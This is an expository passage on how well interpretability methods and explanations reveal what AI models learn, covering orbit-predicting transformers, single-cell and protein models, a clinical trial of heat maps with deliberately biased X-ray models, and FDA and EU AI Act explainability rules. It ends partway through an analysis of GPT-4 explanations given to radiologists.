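They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and based the shapes of the orbits on those of known planets around other stars. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either weekly or every six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict which bins the next position would fall in.

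The network reached an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect) on solar systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

To find out whether the network relied on Newton's mechanics, the team looked at how it learned something new. In that mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state of the system, and the state determines everything that happens next. The team invented 100 quantities, each a random weighted sum of the numbers in the state. For each quantity they fine-tuned a copy of the network, which means that they trained it a little further, on 100 examples. If the original network already organised orbits by their state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same prediction from every copy. The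 measure of similarity for two orbits *x* and *x*′ is

similarity = −average over copies of (prediction for *x* − prediction for *x*′)²

The team calculated the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the network relied on the state, its predictions would be similar for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle's. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

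### Five laws of gravity

Next, the team fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions.

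| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The second can't vary by more than a factor of about two, whatever the mass, whereas Newton's force grows a hundredfold when the distance falls to a tenth. The fourth can be negative, which makes no sense for the size of a force. The data and the search program didn't cause these errors, because the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the team gave the true state to a very simple method that relies on the two most similar known examples.

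Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it contains five other laws. The search always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly error, five samples will give five unrelated formulas.

The team also trained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search again returned a wrong law, *m*₁ / *e*^*r*, although this one does weaken with distance. They then gave three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) ten force values from each of five orbits and asked for the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although these models had trained on a lot of physics text.

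The team's experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks trained on transcripts of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the team fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training had rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, which did little to make them distinguish between two boards that permit the same moves. A network may likewise be able to predict an orbit by continuing the curve, without learning the law that produces it.

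### Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. The network had to learn from the data which of the 7,000 bins were neighbours, and it learned this badly. In its internal representation, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. A network needs to measure distance accurately to compute a force that depends on it.

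The researchers replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, a network given up to 100 past positions predicted orbits well, but it still seemed to be fitting ellipses. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers gave the network only two positions, probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

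Some school physics explains the change. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Acceleration is force per unit of mass. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse, so a network given only two has to work out the acceleration to predict how the path will bend. With 100 points, it can fit the ellipse, which also gives better predictions because the noise in individual points matters less. Training for accuracy therefore favoured Kepler's approach even after the researchers fixed the problem with the bins.

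This result partly restores the hope that networks learn laws. The evidence comes from probes, so the network may not use the force they detect. The simplified data also kept the star's pull the same in every system, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more. Someone studying a system with an unknown law wouldn't know what to restrict.

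### Genes that are active together

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on data from roughly 30 million cells. The data records how active each gene is in each cell, and the models learn to predict part of a cell's profile from the rest. Biologists hoped the models would also learn which genes control which. Much of that control comes from transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off.

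A network can predict gene activity without learning which genes control which. If factor A switches on genes B and C, then B and C will be active in the same cells, a pattern called co-expression, and a network can predict either from the other. But a drug that blocks B wouldn't affect C. As with the pneumonia records, the data doesn't show what would happen if somebody intervened.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looked for regulation inside both networks. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each of Geneformer's 18 layers for 2,000 cells from K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. He did the same for scGPT's 12 layers with 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. This gave 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. These totals are a poor guide to how many concepts the networks contain,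 because he chose the number of features per layer in advance (4,608 for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT) and nearly all of them were active.

The labels are more informative. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped with any gene group in five biological databases more than chance would predict. He found a match for 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's. One feature, for example, responded most to genes involved in cell division.

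Kendiukhov also switched off 50 well-labelled Geneformer features one at a time. Switching off the typical feature changed the network's output for the genes in its label 2.36 times as much as for other genes, so the network seems to use at least some of these groupings. The same test on scGPT showed no difference, but there he had to give every gene a placeholder activity value, which probably weakened the effect.

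To test for regulation, he used an experiment in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time in K562 cells. He chose 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets. Turning down a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), while his goal had been at least 30%.

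To test whether the autoencoder had missed the regulation because it was trained on only one type of cell, Kendiukhov trained new autoencoders on a mixture of tissues. The best layer matched five of the 48 factors. None of the original three was among them, so the matches look more like chance than better detection of the same knowledge. He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoders.

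That is probably right, but the test would miss a lot of regulation even if the model encoded it. The database of known targets contains only a fraction of the real ones. An average of 2.5 features responded to each gene, with 20 cells per gene to detect them, so each factor had few chances to produce a match. Running the same test on a network that definitely encodes regulation would show how to interpret the result of three out of 48. Kendiukhov ran the test only on Geneformer, so the result doesn't extend to scGPT.

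### What the attention weights add

A transformer's attention weights control how much its representation of one gene draws on each of the others. Some biologists have read them as a map of which genes regulate which. In a companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) asked how well these weights predict which genes change when someone turns down a given gene.

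| Method of ranking the genes | AUROC in K562 cells | AUROC in retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in Geneformer | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Co-expression with the gene turned down | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene varies between cells | 0.881 | 0.866 |

In K562 cells, a network trained on 30 million cells did no better than a simple correlation from one dataset. Attention did better than co-expression in the retinal cells, but worse in an experiment that increased gene expression instead of reducing it (0.55 against 0.65). The claim that attention merely captures co-expression therefore holds in K562 cells but not in general.

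The last row of the table, variation between cells, is more damaging. This variation is a property of each gene alone, so it ranks genes the same way whichever gene the biologists turn down. It still does well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. A model using this and two other simple gene statistics reached 0.895 in K562 cells, and adding the attention weights made no difference.

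Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the units that compute these weights, by how well they matched known regulation, then disabled some of them. The best-matching heads mattered no more than the others. Removing the top 50 left the score almost unchanged, at 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697.

### Binding sites in protein models

Interpretability research has produced more encouraging results on protein models, which train on the amino acid sequences of natural proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They compared the autoencoders' features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database where curators record binding sites, recurring structural patterns and other information about proteins.

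In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known concept, covering up to 143 different concepts. The network's individual neurons gave at most 46 matches, covering 15 concepts. To count as a match, a feature had to score above 0.5 on F1 in both the data used for matching and fresh data. F1 combines how often a feature is right when it activates with how many cases it finds. Simon and Zou gave a feature credit for a whole region of a protein if it marked any part of it. For example, one feature marks just two positions in a family of regions that are hundreds of amino acids long. It finds only 1.1% of the positions, but under their scoring it finds 100% of the regions. This scoring is reasonable for a specialised feature, but it makes matches easier to get.

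Simon and Zou also repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. None of the copy's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to single types of amino acid. The Swiss-Prot matches in the original model must therefore reflect something that ESM-2 learned.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied a stricter test to descriptions of features in a network that predicts protein structures. A language model described each of 17 features in a sentence, and the researchers turned each description into a prediction. For example, a feature said to respond to amino acids that hold a zinc atom should activate more often at recorded zinc-binding sites than at the same types of amino acid elsewhere. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acids, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about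 the amino acids' surroundings held up. The other five were plausible but went beyond the evidence.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

A match with a known binding site shows that the network has learned a pattern in the sequences, but not that it has learned the chemistry of binding. Evolution preserves the amino acids at a binding site, so the same combinations recur in many proteins, and a network could learn them as it might learn a common phrase. Simon and Zou themselves cite evidence that protein models mainly store such evolutionary patterns. A network that had learned the chemistry and one that had learned only the patterns would both match Swiss-Prot, so a scientist can't tell from the match which one she has.

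The feature may also play no part in the network's predictions. Jedryszek and Crook point out that only an intervention on the network could show whether it does. The same doubt applies to attention weights. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that in one protein model up to 63% of the strongest attention weights link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review warns that this doesn't prove the model relies on the structure.

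A scientist looking for discoveries also cares most about the features that match no known concept. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of ESM-2's features. The rest may include new biology, since the lists of known concepts are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. But the unlabelled features may also include noise and accidents of training. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025), an immunologist examined features from scGPT and another cell model. For nearly half of them, neither she nor an automatic search of known pathways found an interpretation. A high success rate on labelled features doesn't carry over to unlabelled ones, because the labelled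 features are those that resemble something already known.

A prediction about something unknown is riskier, so its success counts for more. If a feature implies that changing one amino acid will make a protein fall apart at a lower temperature, and nobody has tried the change, nobody can have adjusted the label or the scoring to fit the answer. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features that pick out known causes of heat resistance in small antibodies, along with amino acids that nobody had linked to it. A laboratory could test this link by replacing those amino acids and measuring the effect. The antibiotic compounds passed a similar test when they stopped bacteria from growing.

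Rediscovering known results is still useful for checking a method before relying on it. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested their method on photographs of butterflies labelled only by subspecies. It gave high ranks to the wing markings that experts use to tell lookalike subspecies apart. The researchers say that finding a trait nobody knew about remains future work.

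### Building the structure in

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, draw a general conclusion from the orbit, cell and protein studies. They argue that interpretability research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". If training rewards only prediction, nothing pushes the network to organise what it learns around mechanisms. A mechanism, their basic unit, is a set of variables and a rule for how they change, which the model can reuse in many situations. Newton's law is an example that applies very widely. Later analysis can't extract a mechanism the network hasn't learned, so they want developers to encourage explanatory structure during training.

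The orbit experiments support them, since limiting the network to two positions changed what it learned. Vafa and colleagues also mention an earlier project that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data by building Newton's laws of motion into the network. But both successes relied on physics that people already knew. The two-position network predicted less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses, so a developer choosing by test score would have rejected the network that was better for science.

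Deciding what to build into a model of the cell is harder, because nobody has a short law to start from. Kendiukhov suggests changing the training task instead, so that the network must predict what happens when someone switches a gene off. This would supply information about cause and effect that ordinary cell data lacks, and nobody would have to guess the form of the law first.

### Suggesting a hypothesis and justifying it

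Many scientists who use these methods can accept all this and keep using them. Claye and colleagues, for instance, offer their features as a source of hypotheses, which experiments can test even if the network has learned only co-expression.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that what scientists can understand with a model is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity. A network that detects melanoma in photographs does fairly well by this standard, because other research already connects the appearance of a mole with the disease. The pneumonia model does worse, even though doctors could easily read its asthma term, because they could not learn from that term how dangerous asthma is.

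In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede uses an older distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether it is true. In one of his examples, a network's predictions pointed mathematicians towards a relationship between two ways of describing a knot, and they then proved a theorem about it. The proof does not use the network, so nobody needs to understand the network to accept the theorem. Opacity becomes a problem when the model's output is itself the evidence, as when a biologist claims that one gene controls another because Geneformer's attention weights connect them.

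This answers Posner and colleagues only in part. They want systems that discover mechanisms on their own, and a list of leads for people to test falls well short of that. The leads may also be worse than those a scientist could get more easily. In K562 cells, a biologist who used attention weights to choose which genes to measure would have found fewer affected genes than one who picked the most variable genes. Picking the most variable genes would have taught the biologist little about the particular gene she had turned down, and attention ought to help with this. But when Kendiukhov compared affected genes with unaffected ones of similar activity and variability, the AUROC for attention was only 0.609, and attention still added nothing to the simple gene statistics.

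## Heat maps shown to hospital clinicians, and what the law asks for

A doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe has less time to choose a treatment than a biologist has to test a lead, so an explanation meant to expose a bad prediction has to do so at once. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps can do this.

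Their randomised trial, published in *JAMA*, involved 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. A patient could have more than one of these, and the right treatment depends on the cause.

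Each clinician saw up to nine patients, the first two without AI advice and the next six with it. Three of those six came with advice from a sound model, and the other three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

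| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore rules out the possibility that they recovered all of the loss, but the true effect could be anything from slight harm to recovering nearly two thirds of it.

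On these estimates, the gain from the model's sound predictions outweighs the loss from its biased ones only if bias affects fewer than about 20% of patients. When clinicians also see heat maps, the limit is about 33%. Showing the heat maps would therefore be slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

### How the researchers built the bias

The trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more. The third always gave a high probability of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases and received standard predictions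 for the other two diagnoses.

Real models can learn such rules from their data. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of records in which doctors have missed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that women are at lower risk.

The team produced a heat map for the pneumonia bias by training a network to predict age, then presented the network to clinicians as a pneumonia model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the example the university published, the colour lies over the bones, whose density falls with age, not the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had meant the maps to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the predictions.

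Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This fits how the researchers built the models, which erred by reporting diseases that patients didn't have. A clinician who accepted such a diagnosis might give antibiotics to someone whose real problem was heart failure.

### Why a heat map over the bones did not warn people

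AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had no reason to look for a warning of it in the heat maps. A clinician who doesn't know this might think that colour over the spine means the map is imprecise, or that the network found something she missed. To read it as a warning, she would have to work out that the bones reveal age and that the network had used age in place of signs of infection.

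A clinician who worked this out still would not know whether the patient had pneumonia, since many 84-year-olds do. She could only ignore the prediction and rely on her own judgement. If every clinician had done that, accuracy should have returned to about 73%, but it stayed well below that.

Bias is also hard to see in a single patient, because a high pneumonia score for one old man with a cough does not seem odd. A clinician who saw the same score for fifty old patients in a row would become suspicious even without a heat map, but each clinician in the trial saw only three biased predictions.

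The way heat maps work adds another problem. Grad-CAM is the most common method in the 51 studies covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the systematic review from 2026. It uses one of the last layers of an image network, where many pattern detectors each produce a coarse grid of numbers showing where they found their pattern. The method calculates

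heat map = positive part of Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ

where *A*ₖ is the grid from detector *k*, and *α*ₖ is the average change in the prediction for a small increase in the numbers on that grid. The sum keeps the location and discards the identity of the detector. Suppose that, at one spot on the lung, a detector for cloudy tissue has the value 2 and a weight of 0.5. In another patient, a detector for rib edges has the value 4 at the same spot and a weight of 0.25. Both contribute 1.0, so both patients get the same colour there, although the network has found a sign of disease in one and a rib in the other.

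Even a faithful map can therefore mark the right place when the network has used the wrong evidence, and faithfulness has to be tested separately. The trial was an easier test of heat maps, because the marked place was itself wrong. But the clinicians answered a web survey without a patient in front of them, their median age was only 34, and they were not specialists in reading images. Radiologists might have been quicker to notice that the colour was on the bones.

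### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

Two years before the trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had argued against relying on such explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Cinà, Röber and colleagues set out the argument and reply to it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general. But a clinician with one patient usually can't tell whether the explanation makes sense, so she relies on unsupported intuition. If the map highlights a kidney, she recognises it and assumes the network did too. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended thorough validation instead, and cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical models.

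Babic and colleagues made a related objection in *Science* the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they called what people gain from post hoc explanations "ersatz understanding" because it gives them a false impression that they know how the opaque model works.

Clinicians want explanations of single predictions more than any other kind, though the critics think these are the weakest. The review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* found 12 studies in which health professionals stressed their importance, mostly because they wanted to know which variables had influenced the result.

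Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism mostly applies to images. Unlike a single pixel, a BMI or glucose level has meaning on its own, so a clinician who sees which measurements drove a prediction can consider whether they make sense. They are right about this difference. Doctors could spot the fault in the pneumonia model's asthma term, for example, because the variable had a meaning. But readable variables might not have exposed the biases in Jabbour's trial, because obesity does raise the risk of heart failure and old age the risk of pneumonia. An explanation that listed "BMI" as the main reason would have sounded sensible, but it would not have shown the clinician that the model gave the same answer for *every* patient with a BMI of 30 or more.

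They also point out that doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infection and blood tests that don't. An explanation is one more item to weigh. If it shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds that result worrying, she has a specific reason to discount the prediction. This seems to be the strongest argument for explaining single predictions. The doctor's situation is another example of the broken-leg problem, but a heat map on an X-ray can't help much with it because the map shows nothing about blood tests or the patient's history.

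Another reply is that individual users can report strange explanations, which helps the hospital find faults in the whole model. Jabbour's results weaken this idea less than they seem to, because reporting could work even if most clinicians missed a bad heat map, as long as a few noticed and somebody followed up their reports. The trial measured diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show how many clinicians would have reported a problem.

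Cinà and colleagues compare the misuse of explanations with that of *p*-values, which researchers often misunderstand but few people would abandon. They recommend training, which is reasonable because many of the trial's clinicians had never heard of biased models, but another trial should test whether training works.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* surveys both sides and includes a more philosophical defence, which is that a simplified account of a network could be a real explanation, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand gases despite leaving out nearly everything about real molecules. The comparison is limited because physicists know when the gas law fails, while clinicians generally don't know when a heat map does.

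### Evidence since the trial

The systematic review includes a study that separates the effect of a heat map from the effect of the prediction. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map added. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice might explain some of it, because the surgeons went through the conditions in that order. The review still counts the study among those in which explanations improved diagnosis. It cites the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points.

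Another study tested an AI with Grad-CAM heat maps in the routine work of an emergency department. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. This was the only real-time deployment among the eight studies the review rated as low risk of bias. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate, while trust stayed the same.

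In the review, 76% of the studies that directly measured understanding found that explanations helped clinicians understand the output, and 73% of those that directly measured trust found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong classifications.

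More trust can still raise average accuracy, as in the example of the thousand patients. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from an experiment on chest X-rays. The experiment compared local explanations (boxes drawn around suspicious areas) with global ones (a typical X-ray of the suggested disease). The 220 physicians were told that the advice came from an AI, but radiologists had prepared both the advice and the explanations. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with typical images, but this difference was not significant.

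Physicians accepted advice with boxes more readily and after less thought than advice with typical images, whether or not the advice was right. This improved their overall accuracy because six of the eight predictions each physician saw were right. At that rate, overall accuracy is about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical images. The gain would shrink for a model that was wrong more often. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show that boxes are better than no explanation.

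Kraft and colleagues' own study was more favourable to transparency. Eight professionals marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. They worked alone, with an opaque AI, or with a transparent one, and the AI's suggestions appeared either from the start or only after they had finished a first pass. The transparent version showed the signals that had most influenced each suggestion, the AI's confidence and the threshold it used. When the professionals used the AI to check their completed work, their median score for finding individual events was about 30% higher with the transparent version than with the opaque one.

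The score measured agreement with the clinical standard used to train the AI, so a person who trusted the AI more would tend to score higher. The experiment with chess grandmasters had the same weakness. The transparent version also combined several kinds of information, and the confidence display may have contributed more to the effect than the marked signals. The study had only eight participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none, though most preferred getting suggestions from the start, which was faster.

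Asking people to judge first gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's. The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit also changed how people received the advice. One deliberately slowed clinicians down, and the other gave them contrasting explanations to weigh. The design of the whole task may therefore matter more than the heat map.

Different explanations also let people check different things. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one kind of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but it didn't let them check the logic that turned the lesions into a stage. People trusted one explanation most because it resembled clinical reasoning, which would be reassuring only if the model really reasoned that way.

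### The American test of independent review

US law uses explanations to help decide which software escapes regulation as a medical device. The rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and the current official interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the agency issued in January. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four conditions:

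1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

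Software that meets all four conditions is exempt, and the FDA can regulate software that fails any of them as a device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A company can therefore sell an opaque model if it goes through device regulation, so the fourth condition does not create a general duty to explain.

The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth condition mostly concern the model as a whole. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that professionals should see relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown (a missing blood test, for example).

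The agency also considers whether the professional has time for a review. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance takes into account how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. This makes sense given the maze example, where a drawn path helps only someone who has time to trace it.

The X-ray models in Jabbour's trial would fail the first condition because they analyse images, and adding a heat map would not exempt them. The trial therefore does not directly test the American exemption, but it does test the assumption behind the fourth condition, that a professional who can see the basis of a recommendation will judge it independently. That condition concerns the software's intended purpose, and its wording does not require a developer to show that clinicians who review the basis catch more errors.

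### The European duties and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as "high-risk". Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions supplied with each system must cover its accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but the article doesn't prescribe heat maps or any other technique.

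Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to reading the output.

Article 86 lets people, including patients, ask an organisation to explain a decision for which it relied on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses such as emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare. It does not cover software that is high-risk only because it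 is a medical device, so a patient whose X-ray was analysed by an ordinary diagnostic model would usually have to rely on other laws.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list of uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

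### Whether the evidence supports these demands

The trial gives regulators good reason not to accept a heat map as proof that clinicians can oversee a model. The maps were meant to look wrong, and the clinicians still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI. Under Article 14, a hospital would need to show more than its software's ability to display an explanation. A short warning about automation bias may not be enough either, since nobody has shown that it would have helped these clinicians.

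The evidence better supports the duty to report performance for particular groups. A table of errors by age would have shown that the biased pneumonia model wrongly flagged patients over 80, and one by BMI would have shown the heart failure model's bias. Someone could have read these tables before any clinician used the software. The COPD model's errors depended on an image filter, so a table would have revealed them only if the developer had thought to compare X-rays processed in different ways. A table can also mislead if the recorded outcomes are wrong in the same way as the model, as in Wiens's example of missed heart failure in women.

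Validation, which Ghassemi and her co-authors prefer, therefore looks better supported than a requirement to explain every prediction. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation, but argue that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive clinical trial. Jabbour's results don't count against that use, because a developer can look at many heat maps, compare groups and run further tests.

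The right in Article 86 needs a different defence, because its purpose is not to make diagnoses more accurate. A patient sent to the back of a queue may want to know whether software contributed to that decision and whether the hospital used the wrong facts about her. Trials of diagnostic accuracy can't settle when an opaque system is acceptable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviews the ethical arguments, including the view that decisions with more serious consequences call for more justification and the opposing consideration that an opaque system may be acceptable where the alternative is no care, as in regions with few specialists.

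Where rules rely on professionals catching errors, regulators could ask for direct evidence that they catch them. A developer would show clinicians right and wrong predictions, with and without the explanation, and report their accuracy on each separately. Jabbour and colleagues did roughly this with a web survey of 457 people, so a company that wants to sell software to hospitals should be able to afford it.

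## Written explanations from language models for doctors and the public

A language model can name a finding in a lung image, connect it with the patient's history and argue for a diagnosis, whereas a heat map can only mark the area. The written explanation gives a doctor more claims to check, but the added detail may also persuade people who can't check them.

### Three ways to advise a radiologist

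*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. A case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, in one of three formats.

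| Format of the advice | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4 right | Change in radiologists' accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 |

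Step-by-step reasoning also beat the short answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and background, the gap was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

The short answer usually gave some reasons for its diagnosis, so the experiment mostly compares a short justification with a long one. In one case, a 59-year-old woman has pain in an eye that has been blind for years. Scans show a mass in the eye socket and many in the liver, and surgeons remove the eye, partly to obtain tissue. The short answer mentions these masses and suggests a cancer that has spread, probably from the eye. The step-by-step answer diagnoses melanoma of the eye and lists six supporting points.

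### Where the 7.2 points came from

Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice suggest a different explanation.

Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 did not make radiologists better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses than a short answer did. They rejected 69.6% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 gave a short answer, they rejected 69.4% of the wrong diagnoses if the explanation was also wrong and 75.0% if the explanation was right.

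The gain came from the cases where GPT-4 was right. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format and 15 in the short one. The published percentages imply that radiologists followed right advice 92.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 88.9% with the short answer. The share of all cases they got right by following right advice was therefore

step-by-step: 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9%

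short answer: 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7%

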